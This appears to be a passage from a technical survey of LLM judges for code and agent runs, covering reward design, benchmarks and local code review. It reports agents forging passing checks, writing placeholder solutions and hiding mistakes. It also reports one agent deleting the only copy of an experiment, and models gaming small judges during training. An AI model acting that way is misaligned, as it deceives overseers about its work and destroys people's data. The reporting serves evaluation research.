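One program used zero to mean "no minimum given", but zero is also a legal minimum. Arbiter submitted the smallest possible case, an array of one number whose minimum must be 0. The program returned that no such array exists, although a single zero is a valid answer. The official tests did not include this case. In training, such a find adds 0.10 to the reward, so that proof counts for more than agreement with an incomplete set of tests.

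The reward scheme can favor accepting a program that is probably faulty if the judge can't demonstrate the fault. Suppose the judge assigns probability q to the program being faulty, but has found only a legal input that doesn't break it. The expected reward is 0.20 × q for rejecting the program and 1 − q for accepting it, so accepting has the higher expected reward unless q is above 83%.

As a remedy, Deng and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.5 for accepting a faulty program, which by the same calculation lowers the break-even point to 59%. They compared judges trained with and without the penalty, partway through training, on 630 hard programs, of which 210 were correct. The penalty raised the precision of acceptances from 77.8% to 81.0% but cut recall on correct programs from 76.7% to 62.9%. The stricter judge accepted about 15 fewer faulty programs and rejected 29 more correct ones. Arbiter's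 final version has no penalty, but a team that merges whatever the judge accepts might want one and could adjust its size.

Long answers caused a separate problem. In one run, the median response grew from about 23,000 to 30,000 tokens within 50 training steps, and the share of reviews that ended before finishing, almost all at the 30-minute limit, rose from 14% to 27%. Over a longer period of the same experiment, verdict accuracy fell from 74.8% to 57.8% while counterexample success stayed near 60%, so counterexample success alone would not have revealed the decline.

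To fix this, Deng and colleagues subtracted 0.6 from the reward for successful reviews that were much longer than other successful reviews of the same program. With a permanent penalty, the judge began ending searches too early, so they applied it for 20 steps at a time whenever the reward stopped rising.

A script can check unit tests as well as counterexamples. *CVeDRL* (2026) trains a model to write unit tests, rewards tests that have the right form and run properly, and adjusts the reward for branches of the code that are hard to reach. Several reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar final results, which suggests that the reward deserves more attention than the choice of algorithm.

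### How much better Arbiter became

The main test is USACO-Judge, the set of 900 contest programs with checked labels described earlier. Five language models and five human competitors wrote the programs for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. A third of the programs are correct, so a judge that rejected everything would score 66.7%. With tools but no training, the base model did hardly better, at 71.4%. Training raised its score to 87.4%.

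The next table splits the result by difficulty. The share of faulty programs accepted is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| | Correct programs not accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Faulty programs broken by a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems, before training | 18% | 6% | 79% |
| Easy problems, after | 15% | 1% | 97% |
| Hard problems, before training | 39% | 21% | 46% |
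| Hard problems, after | 33% | 7% | 79% |

Training cut false acceptances by two-thirds or more but improved verdicts on correct programs much less. Arbiter still rejects a third of the correct solutions to hard problems. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the incentive to accept, and may be due to the large share of faulty programs in its training. Some of the improvement on faulty programs probably also comes from returning a usable verdict more often, since the untrained model's figures are consistent only if about a tenth of the faulty programs on hard problems got no usable verdict.

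Over the whole set, Arbiter rejects about 27% of correct programs and accepts about 5% of faulty ones. If 10% of the programs were faulty, as in a codebase that is mostly sound, just 28% of its rejections would be right. A team could avoid the wrong rejections by acting only when Arbiter's counterexample really does break the program. This would catch about 85% of the faulty programs in this set and never block a correct one. Confirming a counterexample requires knowing the right output, however. In a contest, a reference solution supplies it. In ordinary work, a developer would have to work it out from the requirement, though checking one input is much quicker than reviewing a whole program.

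Across all the faulty programs, the success rate for finding counterexamples rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. The base model's rate without tools was 16.1%. The programs include 1,525 from UOJ-Bench, which draws on a Chinese contest site. These lower the overall rates because 1,046 of them had passed the site's standard tests before another user found an input on which they failed. Arbiter found counterexamples for about half of those 1,046.

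Much larger models still do better. GPT-5.5, without tools, broke 81.5% of all the faulty programs and gave the right verdict on 90.8% of the hard USACO programs, compared with 84.5% for Arbiter. Deng and colleagues estimate that the generated text costs $0.29 per review for GPT-5.5 and less than half a cent for Arbiter. But Arbiter generates 35,000 to 47,000 tokens per program. On a local machine that produces 50 tokens per second, one review would take 12 to 16 minutes, which is acceptable overnight but too slow for a developer waiting for the result.

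### Choosing and repairing programs with Arbiter

Arbiter is also good at choosing among attempts. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote 64 programs for each problem in a recent set from LiveCodeBench, and Arbiter reviewed every one. A random choice among the programs it accepted was correct 82.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% for a random choice among all 64 and 86.3% for a perfect judge. Reviewing each program eight times raised the figure to 84.6%, but took 512 reviews per problem instead of 64.

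The best-known result is a case study that Deng and colleagues ran on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), outside the competition. The IOI is a contest for school students with six problems and at most 50 submissions for each. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the programs, Arbiter reviewed them, and GPT-OSS-120B revised the rejected ones up to five times. The expected score rose from 240.5 points to 385.5, above the 361.1 needed for a gold medal. When GPT-OSS-120B revised its programs using the official judge's verdicts instead of Arbiter's reviews, the expected score was 334.6.

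The limit on submissions explains a good part of that gap. Each official verdict uses up a submission and Arbiter's reviews don't, so the method using Arbiter could start with 50 programs for each target, while the one using official verdicts could start with only ten per problem. The two methods also used different amounts of computation. The result shows that a judge helps when official feedback is scarce, but it is weaker evidence about whether Arbiter's feedback is better than official feedback.

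In an experiment on USACO problems, the review's written diagnosis helped the code's author with repairs more than the counterexample script did in 10 of 12 comparisons, and providing both brought no consistent gain over the diagnosis alone. The counterexample is thus most useful as a training signal and as proof. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses and found 83% correct. Of the 65 that were wrong, 37 claimed a bug in a program with full marks, without giving a counterexample.

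Arbiter's error rates varied widely between these experiments. It rejected about 3% of correct programs while guiding repairs and 27% in the main test, although the problems came from the same 2026 contests. One likely reason is that the models writing the programs solve easy problems far more often, so most of the correct programs in the repair experiment were easy to recognise. The main test took a fixed number of correct programs from every problem at each level. Error rates also depended on which model wrote the program. Arbiter accepted 9.7% of GPT-OSS-120B's faulty programs and 2.7% of those by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model it was trained from.

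### A smaller judge that can run Python

In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters to use a Python tool. The 26,000 training examples for their method, TIR-Judge, go well beyond code to include mathematics, safety, general helpfulness and instructions such as a minimum word count. The judge can score one answer or choose among several.

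TIR-Judge gives a reward of 1 when the verdict is correct, the answer has the required format, and any code runs without errors in at most three calls. A correct verdict that fails either of the other conditions earns 0.1, and a wrong verdict earns 0. On safety and helpfulness questions, the judge earns the full reward only if it runs no code. Unlike Arbiter, TIR-Judge doesn't require evidence that the code found anything, so a correct verdict can earn the full reward even if the code tests nothing relevant.

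Xu and colleagues tried two ways of training the judges. In one, the judge first learns to copy about 10,000 successful judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other uses no teacher and alternates between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on the judge's own best attempts. The table gives accuracy on *CodeJudgeBench*, the test described earlier in which one of two answers to a programming problem is correct.

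| | 4B, choosing between two | 8B, choosing between two | 8B, scoring each separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no tool | 34.5% | 60.8% | 54.9% |
| Before training, with tool | 29.2% | 54.9% | 45.9% |
| Trained without a teacher | 70.8% | 69.3% | 60.8% |
| Trained with a teacher | 69.8% | 70.0% | 61.9% |

Giving the untrained models a Python tool made them worse. A tool is of little use until the model has learned when to run code and what to run. Training without a teacher reduced the share of the 8B judge's code with syntax errors from 5.0% to 1.2%, while training with one reduced it to 3.7%.

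The 4B model started far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable or consistent choice. Its large gain may come as much from fixing that as from better judgment. The 8B model's gain of about 9 points is a better guide, but it is measured against the model with thinking mode off. Jiang and colleagues measured 65.6% for Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark with thinking on, so the advantage over simply letting the model reason may be nearer 4 points, though the two studies may not be fully comparable.

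The trained 8B judge gets only 61 to 62% when it scores each program separately, which is closer to reviewing a single change. Xu and colleagues also trained judges on the same data without Python. The judges with Python did better on reasoning and on instructions that can be checked by counting, but slightly worse on chat and safety.

A small team can train a judge this way. One round of reinforcement learning took 8 to 12 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and the whole procedure took one to two days.

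### Comparing the three designs

| | Aletheia | Arbiter | TIR-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5B, 7B, 14B | 35B, 3B active | 4B, 8B |
| Code task in the test | Find the one correct program among two to five | Accept or reject one program | Choose the better of two answers |
| Runs code | No | Yes, up to 30 calls | Yes, up to 3 calls |
| Full reward requires | The right choice | A working counterexample, or a correct acceptance | The right choice, format and error-free code |
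| Best score on the hardest code test | 67.6% | 84.5% | 70.8% |
| Score without reading the code | 32% | 67% | 50% |

All three studies found that reinforcement learning can produce a judge that does much better than guessing or always giving the same verdict, and all three rewarded or penalised something besides the verdict. Two of them also support learning from fresh attempts. Venkatkrishna and colleagues got lower averages at every model size without fresh attempts, and Xu and colleagues saw only modest gains when they fine-tuned the judge on its own successful attempts without reinforcement learning.

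Results differ on whether tools help before training. Access to Python lowered the 8B model's accuracy on code, while the untrained 35B model broke more than twice as many faulty programs with tools as without. The larger model may write better tests, but it also had ten times as many tool calls and a different task.

The scores in the table can't be used to rank the methods. Arbiter's 84.5% is 18 points above a judge that always gives the same verdict, and the best Aletheia judge's 67.6% is more than 35 points above guessing, but the Aletheia judge could assume that one program was correct and Arbiter could not. The models also come from different generations, and only Arbiter's study reports enough to calculate the rates of false rejection and false acceptance for single programs. A fair comparison would give all three judges the same programs one at a time and measure both rates.

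Arbiter's reward is also the hardest to reproduce. It needs a correct solution for every training problem and a program that checks whether an input is legal. Deng and colleagues had experienced programmers write these checks for all 39 test problems. Contest problems suit this reward because they state exactly which inputs are allowed. For a bug in a real project, the developers' fix could serve as the correct solution, but few projects define which inputs are legal, so a judge might be rewarded for inputs that no user would send.

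## Judging what an agent did

An agent's run is harder to judge than a short program because the evidence is spread over a long record, much of which the agent wrote itself. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) measured how many runs of a coding agent fit into their judge's context. They also had the judge pick one of 32 runs for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Context in tokens | Runs that fit | Tasks solved by the judge's pick |
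|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

With 16,000 tokens the judge could score almost none of the runs, so 66.8% is about what a random pick would achieve. Raising the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens let the judge score only another 11% of the runs but led to 2.4% more of the tasks being solved, probably because the longest runs come from hard tasks, where attempts are more likely to differ. Long runs also delay the judge's answer, since a local machine that reads 1,000 tokens per second needs about a minute to read a 64,000-token run.

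The end of the record of an agent's run is a poor guide to what happened. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs of agents that fixed software, worked in a terminal or analysed biological data. In about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own. After a first mistake, the agents failed the task in 69.5% of runs and never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong in 38.5%. Some wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing check.

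### The result or the steps

Judging whether a run solved its task is different from finding mistakes in its steps. Of the 2,518 runs, 343 solved the task despite a mistake, and 588 failed although annotators could not identify any single step as the mistake. A judge that found every run with a mistake and marked exactly those runs as failed would therefore be wrong about the result of 37% of the runs. In software work, where a failing test often alerts the agent to a mistake in time to fix it, 44% of the solved runs contained a mistake.

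Checking an agent's steps can reveal harm that a test of the result would miss. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved. The number of solved runs flagged for an irreversible destructive action ranged from 3 to 14, depending on which model did the audit.

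Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of the runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE and tested six large models on it. The models identified the exact first mistake in 7 to 27% of the flawed software runs and 23 to 32% of the flawed terminal runs. When deciding only whether a run contained a mistake, just one of the six models did better on software than flagging every run would, and four did on terminal work. The best F1 scores were 69.9% for software and 88.2% for terminal work, compared with 67.5% and 85.7% for flagging every run.

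The models also make very different kinds of errors, which the F1 scores don't show. The reported precision and recall imply that GPT-5.5 flagged about 55% of the flawless software runs and 80% of the flawless terminal runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 17% of the flawless software runs, but it missed 68% of the flawed ones. Size alone evidently doesn't make a model a good judge of trajectories.

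### What each stage of training fixed in SWE-Critix

Hu and Chong trained SWE-Critix to judge results, starting from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which fits on a workstation when compressed. The judge reads the issue and the whole trajectory, writes an analysis and then gives a yes-or-no verdict.

For supervised fine-tuning, Hu and Chong gave GPT-5.5 pairs of runs at the same issue, one successful and one failed. GPT-5.5 summarised what each run did, what mistakes it made and what decided the outcome. They then reworked these comparisons into analyses of single runs, which gave 10,390 training examples. Next, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on about 109,000 other runs, half of them successful, using only the test results as feedback. The table shows how the model did on the 43,445 test runs at each stage.

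| | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57% | 66% | 78% |
| Balanced accuracy | 43% | 65% | 75% |
| Successful runs accepted | 85% | 67% | 85% |
| Failed runs rejected | 0.3% | 62% | 64% |
| Rejections that were right | 75% | 49% | 69% |

The untrained model behaved almost exactly like a judge that always answers "success", which would be 66% accurate on these runs. It rejected only 68 runs, correctly identifying 51 of the 14,704 failures. Its accuracy was below 66% only because about 14% of its answers gave no usable verdict.

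Fine-tuning eliminated the unusable answers and trained the model to label runs as failures. But about half of the runs it rejected had succeeded, so its accuracy only matched the constant judge's. Its balanced accuracy rose, which shows that it had learned to tell some successful runs from failed ones.

Reinforcement learning then cut false rejection from 33% to 15%. It hardly changed false acceptance. The judge accepted 38% of failed runs before this training and 36% after it.

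It isn't clear how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself, because that stage used about ten times as many runs as the fine-tuning, and Hu and Chong did not fine-tune a model on the larger set for comparison. Reinforcement learning also took 533 hours on 128 accelerator chips, compared with 15 hours for fine-tuning on the same number of chips. Most teams don't have that much computing power.

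The overall accuracy also hides large differences between the three collections that supplied the tasks.

| Source of tasks | Test runs | Always "success" | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Failed runs rejected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 5,846 | 68% | 52% | 62% | 52% |
| SWE-Rebench | 11,872 | 65% | 71% | 78% | 77% |
| SWE-Smith | 25,727 | 66% | 66% | 82% | 61% |

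On R2E-Gym, even the final model is less accurate than the constant judge. It accepts 67% of the successful runs and 48% of the failed ones, so its approval is weak evidence of success. Hu and Chong suggest that it was trained on too few runs from this source. Another possible reason is that weak tests produced wrong labels.

If a team's agent fails on 10% of its tasks and the judge errs at its overall rates, about a third of the runs the judge rejects would be actual failures. About 4.5% of the runs it accepts would be failures, compared with 10% of all runs. The team would have to measure the judge's error rates again on its own agent.

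### Picking the best of several runs

Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM from a model of the same size and type, but used only supervised fine-tuning. The judge outputs YES or NO without a written analysis, and its score for a run is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a judge with only 4 billion parameters that marks every step of a run as correct or wrong. They choose between runs using the probability Scout gives to each run being correct. The table compares the success rate of a single run with the success rate of the run each judge picked. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks in a command-line terminal, and BixBench consists of biological data analysis tasks.

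| Judge | Tasks | Runs per task | Single run | Judge's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM, 30B | SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6% | 62.0% |
| SWE-RM, 30B | SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0% | 74.6% |
| Scout, 4B | SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| Scout, 4B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| Scout, 4B | BixBench | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Scout's picks also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench and 75.8% on SWE-bench Verified. But Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the lead there is about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% in a single run, 1.2 points less than Scout's picks. The runs Scout was trained on came from earlier collections of terminal and SWE-bench tasks, so its training data may include other attempts at some of the test tasks. Scout was trained on no science runs, so BixBench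 is a fairer test of transfer, and the gain there was 3 points.

Scout's training deals with a trap that is worse for steps than for whole runs. More than 90% of the steps in its training data were correct, so a judge that approved every step would be right most of the time. Averaging the judge's recall on correct and wrong steps would still give this lazy judge 0.5. Rahman and colleagues multiplied the two recalls instead. For a run that contains a mistake, the reward is:

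```
reward = 0.7 × (recall on correct steps × recall on wrong steps)
       + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0)
```

In a run of 30 steps with 3 wrong, a judge that approves everything earns 0. A judge that catches 2 of the 3 wrong steps (0.67) and approves 24 of the 27 correct ones (0.89) earns 0.7 × (0.89 × 0.67) + 0.3, about 0.71. The added 0.3, like Arbiter's small early rewards, gives the judge something to learn from at the start. For a flawless run, the judge earns the first term, which scores the steps, only if it approves every step.

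The number of labelled runs used to train the judge also matters. When Shum and colleagues trained on fewer than 5,000, letting the judge pick from more candidate runs could lower the success rate, because a single failed run with a very high score can be chosen over successful ones. Results were generally better with more than 20,000 training runs. Calibration error also fell with more data, from 0.48 after 500 examples to about 0.07 after 100,000.

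Benchmark runs may be the wrong training data for a judge of everyday work. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They measured real outcomes by the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged change. Judges trained only on benchmark runs did no better than guessing on these outcomes, with an AUC (the chance that a successful piece of work gets a higher score than an unsuccessful one) of 0.45 to 0.48.

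Surviving code is a noisy sign of success, since users also delete good code when they change their minds, and only 4% of some 152,000 pieces of work had this label. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's o3 mark each piece for 24 signs of trouble, such as a misunderstood request, skipped tests or a frustrated reply from the user. They then trained the judge to predict these signs along with survival. On the SWE-bench cases where reranking could help, the judge's pick from eight runs succeeded 15.9 percentage points more often than a random pick. A team with records of its own agent's work could label them in the same way, though it should check some of the marks by hand.

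### Advice while the agent is still working

A small model can also read the record during the run and advise the agent. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to do this every five or ten steps. The critic looks for 12 kinds of error and suggests a direction in a sentence or two, but the agent writes all the code. The critics first learned from Claude Opus 4.6's advice. The 4B critic was then trained on pairs of its own suggestions, one good and one bad. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that six agents solved.

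| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% |

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with judging code. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in only 36% of its runs alone, compared with 79% with the trained critic. After step 100 of 150, the system reminds the agent to submit, which also helped runs with an untrained critic. The gap between the last two columns is better evidence for the training itself. Gandhi and colleagues also report whichever of the two intervals worked better for each pairing, which slightly inflates the results.

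Before fine-tuning, the 8B critic gave poor advice. Only 43% of its answers were in the right format, and 19% contained invented commands. When it did flag an error, it nearly always advised the agent to run its test script. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers in the right format to 86% and eliminated the invented commands.

These results measure how much the advice helps, not how often the critic's diagnosis is right. In a sample taken after fine-tuning, 18% of the critic's suggestions pointed in the wrong direction and another 53% were too vague. The agents still did better with the advice than without it, perhaps because an agent can ignore or recover from a bad suggestion. If a judge wrongly accepts the work at the end of a run, the agent has no further chance to correct it.

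*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) uses a 4B judge even earlier, before the agent acts. The judge scores the proposed action, and that score determines whether the agent generates alternatives for the judge to rank.

### Checking the computer instead of the record

The record of an agent's run sometimes doesn't show whether the agent did the task. For example, if an agent says it saved a file, the last screenshot may not show what the file contains. *Dockerless* (2026) addresses a similar problem in code by training a judge to explore the repository before it judges a patch. In *VERICUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) do the same for agents that operate desktop, mobile and web applications through the screen.

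In VeriCUA, a small judge model with 1, 2 or 4 billion parameters reads the agent's actions and latest screenshots and lists the conditions that the finished task must meet. It marks each condition as met, violated or unresolved. If any condition is clearly violated, the judge can give a verdict immediately. If any condition remains unresolved, a second model, called the probe, inspects the applications and returns its findings. The judge can start up to two rounds of these checks.

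Choosing a good check matters more than making many. One task required speaker notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, as the judge, requested a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict. The trained judge used the probe to look for one slide without notes, which was enough to prove failure.

Wang, Lu and colleagues first fine-tuned the judges on about 1,270 successful judgments by the much larger Kimi-K2.6, then used reinforcement learning with these rewards:

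| | Without a check | After a check |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong verdict | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| No usable verdict | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose a check would settle the matter for certain, so that checking earns a reward of 0.7. Ruling immediately then earns more on average only if the judge is more than 82% likely to be right. These rewards train the judge to ask for evidence only when it is unsure.

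The next table gives the share of verdicts that agreed with an automatic test of the computer's final state, on 414 desktop runs, 100 mobile runs and 100 web runs. All the training used desktop tasks.

| Judge | Desktop | Mobile | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, untrained | 52.3% | 58.8% | 40.5% |
| 1B, trained | 77.1% | 75.5% | 62.3% |
| 2B, untrained | 66.5% | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| 2B, trained | 77.8% | 72.5% | 62.0% |
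| 4B, untrained | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| 4B, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% |

Training helped the smallest judge most, and the gains carried over to phone tasks and, for the 1B and 2B judges, to web tasks. The 4B judge gained just over one percentage point on web tasks, or about one more correct judgment per hundred runs. After training, it was level with GPT-5.4 on desktop tasks, so its lead comes from the two smaller test sets. The 62% accuracy on web tasks is also hard to interpret, because Wang, Lu and colleagues don't report how many of those runs failed. If 60% did, a judge that always answered "failed" would score 60%.

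Without the checks, the trained 4B judge agreed with the test on 74.1% of desktop runs, 8 points less than with them. The standard probe has 35 billion parameters, but a 4-billion-parameter one did just as well, so the judge and probe could run on one workstation. A team using this method needs to keep the agent's environment open after the run and make sure the probe doesn't change it. Wang, Lu and colleagues forbid the probe to save, edit or delete anything. They also tell the judge not to treat words such as "Done" or "saved" in the agent's history as evidence, an instruction that could be given to any judge of trajectories.

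### When the verdict becomes the agent's reward

A team training its own agent may want to use a judge's verdicts as the reward when tests are missing. Training then reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, including any failures it mistakes for successes. Agent World Model cites repeatable verdicts as grounds for using its judge this way, but repeatability doesn't prevent training from reinforcing those mistakes.

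In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found that training was fairly robust to a judge's errors. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question came with a list of weighted criteria, and a judge marked which criteria the model's answer met. Three large models from different companies then graded the trained models' answers.

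Gemma 4 26B, which can run on a workstation, was one of the best judges to train with. On a 100-point scale, models trained with it scored on average within one point of those trained with the best judge in each setting, and grading cost almost 99% less than with the large reference models. Plesner and colleagues chose it after seeing the results, so another team might not do quite as well with it.

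Not every cheap judge worked. LFM2 24B agreed poorly with the reference models, with an F1 of 0.54 on the hard medical questions, and the 1.7B model trained with it was worse after training than before. Qwen3 8B also got worse when it judged its own answers, even though its F1 on those questions was about 0.76, the same as Gemma 4 26B's. Measuring agreement on a fixed test set can rule out a very weak judge, but it didn't reveal Qwen3 8B's failure.

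Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that models trained against small judges could learn to get high scores from the judge without becoming more useful. Liu and colleagues used open-ended requests and a single score from 0 to 9, while Plesner and colleagues had separate criteria for every question, which probably make it harder for an answer that merely looks good to score well. The judges in Liu's study had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and were trained to imitate one larger model, whereas most of Plesner's were larger and used without further training. Liu's training also ran for up to 1,200 steps, which gives a model time to learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Neither study involved code or agents.

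The closest evidence for coding agents comes from Shum and colleagues. They compared two judges that were almost equally good at picking the best run, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they used each judge as the reward in training, one led to steady improvement, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed. The judge that failed had an AUC 0.095 lower and a calibration error about three times as large.

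An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose only the first of four runs succeeds. One judge scores them 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and a second scores them 0.9, 0.85, 0.1 and 0.1. Both give the successful run the highest score. But under GRPO's formula, the second run gets an advantage of −0.37 with the first judge's scores and +0.93 with the second's, so training with the second judge reinforces a failed run almost as strongly as the successful one.

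As a training reward, a good judge's score worked best when combined with test results. Shum and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter agent with rewards from tests alone, and it solved 51.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Adding the judge's score to the test result raised this to 54.8%, perhaps because the score still distinguishes between runs when all pass or all fail. Training with the judge's score alone gave faster progress at first but a weaker final result. With a poorly calibrated judge, the agent solved 15% of the tasks on Terminal Bench, half as many as with tests alone.

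Wang, Lu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter computer-use agent using verdicts from VeriCUA, a trained judge, as the reward. Given four attempts at each of 280 tasks, the agent solved 47.1% of them at least once, up from 43.9% before training. When the untrained version of the judge provided the reward, the agent solved 45.7%, only four tasks fewer. The researchers also compared both judges' verdicts with automatic tests throughout training. The trained judge agreed with the tests 81.4% of the time and the untrained one 77.8%, though the gap narrowed slightly in the second half of training. A team without tests for every task could make the same comparison on a small sample and stop training if the judge's scores rise while the real success rate doesn't.

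## Reviewing pull requests on a local machine

A model that judges a single function compares one piece of code with one description, but a pull request may change dozens of files. A changed line can also be wrong because of code outside the change, such as a function that line calls. A yes/no verdict is less useful for pull requests, because a reviewer can reject a faulty change for the wrong reason and still miss the bug.

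The two most important measures of a pull-request reviewer are the share of known defects that its comments identify and the number of false alarms per change. A false alarm is a comment about a problem that doesn't exist. A comment that matches no known defect may still be right, so someone has to check it before counting it as a false alarm.

### Six known bugs and a 32 GB Mac

*Leaning Into Uncertainty on Code Reviews* describes two weeks of tests in mid-2026 by the developer of darkmux, an open-source program that runs local models as reviewers. The developer, who is chief technology officer of a financial startup, wanted to replace Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, with models running on a Mac Studio. Its 32 GB of memory left room for a model of about 14 to 18 GB.

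In the first attempt, an 8-billion-parameter model reviewed a bug fix and reported the already fixed bug as a serious defect. Adding the author's description of the change to the prompt eliminated this false alarm.

The developer then collected six of the startup's pull requests, each with a bug that a later fix confirmed. Each setup reviewed each pull request three times, for a total of 18 reviews per setup. Most setups saw only the diff, the list of lines that the change adds and removes. The frontier model was one of the strongest commercial models.

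| Reviewer | What it saw | Bug found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local 35B, fixed answer format | diff | 0 of 18 | 0–18% |
| Local 35B, free text | diff | 1 of 18 | 1–26% |
| Frontier model without reasoning, either format | diff | 0 of 18 | 0–18% |
| Frontier model with reasoning, free text | diff | 2 of 18 | 3–33% |
| Frontier model | diff and repository | 5 of 18 | 12–51% |

The intervals treat the 18 reviews as independent, but three reviews of the same bug are likely to have the same result. If they always did, there would be only six independent observations, and the intervals for 0 and 5 of 18 would widen to 0–39% and about 7–66%. Even with the narrower intervals, the rise from 2 to 5 could easily be chance. The table does show that both models missed nearly all of these six bugs, one of which charged customers twice, when they saw only the diff.

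Repository access helped the local model much less. It usually read the codebase for hundreds of thousands of tokens and produced no readable review. In one of three runs, though, it found a bug that the frontier models had never found, in which the code dropped the last day of a date range.

The developer concludes that the problem was the missing code, not the choice of model. The tests only partly support this. On the hardest bug, the local model had the whole repository, and its reasoning trace contained the right function and fix. But its review listed two problems that didn't exist and left out the real one.

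Long reasoning also caused problems. A limit on tokens per turn had been cutting off 43 to 50% of the model's turns in the middle of its reasoning. When the developer removed the limit, some turns finished and produced real findings, but others ran past 50,000 tokens until the time limit stopped them. The early part of a trace did not show which would happen. A German test, *Lokale LLMs als Code-Bug-Analysten* (2026), found the same problem with a compressed Qwen3.8-27B. The model solved seven of eight bugs when the prompt included the code, but it did not finish in any of three attempts on one file.

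### Collecting the code first and reviewing twice

In the developer's next design, an ordinary program does the searching instead of the model. It collects the code a reviewer is likely to need, such as the functions the changed code calls and similar functions nearby. It also lists any names whose definitions are missing and marks every excerpt it has shortened. The model gets this material in small bundles, each built around one changed function.

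In the first pass, a small model assumes that the code has a defect and reports anything suspicious. In the second, another model checks each report against the same bundle and marks it as confirmed, worth a second look, or a false alarm. The developer split the work because no single prompt gave both good detection and few false alarms. Prompts that made a model find the bug also made it report bugs in sound code, and softer prompts made it miss the bug.

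In the first pass, the model was allowed to report suspicions and took 9 to 17 seconds per bundle, though a pull request contains many bundles. When told to report only what it could prove, it had spent 20 to 45 minutes on a case and often reported nothing.

One full run produced 528 reports. The second pass rejected 470 of them, confirmed 29 and marked 29 as worth a second look, which left about ten comments per pull request for a person to read. This pass rejected none of the known bugs that the first pass had caught. Agents running a frontier model then checked 18 of the confirmed reports and found 11 real and 7 false, a precision of 61% with an interval from 39% to 80%.

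The pipeline found three of the five known bugs that the developer considered visible from the diff, and two real bugs that nobody had labelled. That is a clear improvement on 0 or 1 of 18. But the developer designed the system while testing it on these six pull requests, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

Smaller experiments show which parts of the design mattered:

- **The second model.** On one change with no known defect, a 35B model confirmed no false reports. A 4B model given the same reports confirmed ten.
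- **Stated confidence.** The first-pass model could label a report as certain or as a suspicion. It chose "certain" in all seven tests, three of which used sound code.
- **The right code.** A 27B reasoning model found the date-range bug in about two of three attempts when the bundle included a similar function's code, and in none of three without it.
- **Repeated attempts.** Some bugs turned up every time and some never did. Others turned up in 20 to 25% of attempts, so repeating the first pass helped.

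For that last group, the developer gives detection rates of about 76% after five attempts and 94% after ten. These match 1 − 0.75^k for k attempts, so they seem to be calculated from the 25% rate. At 20%, the same formula gives 67% and 89%. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Each extra attempt also produces more false reports for the second pass to reject.

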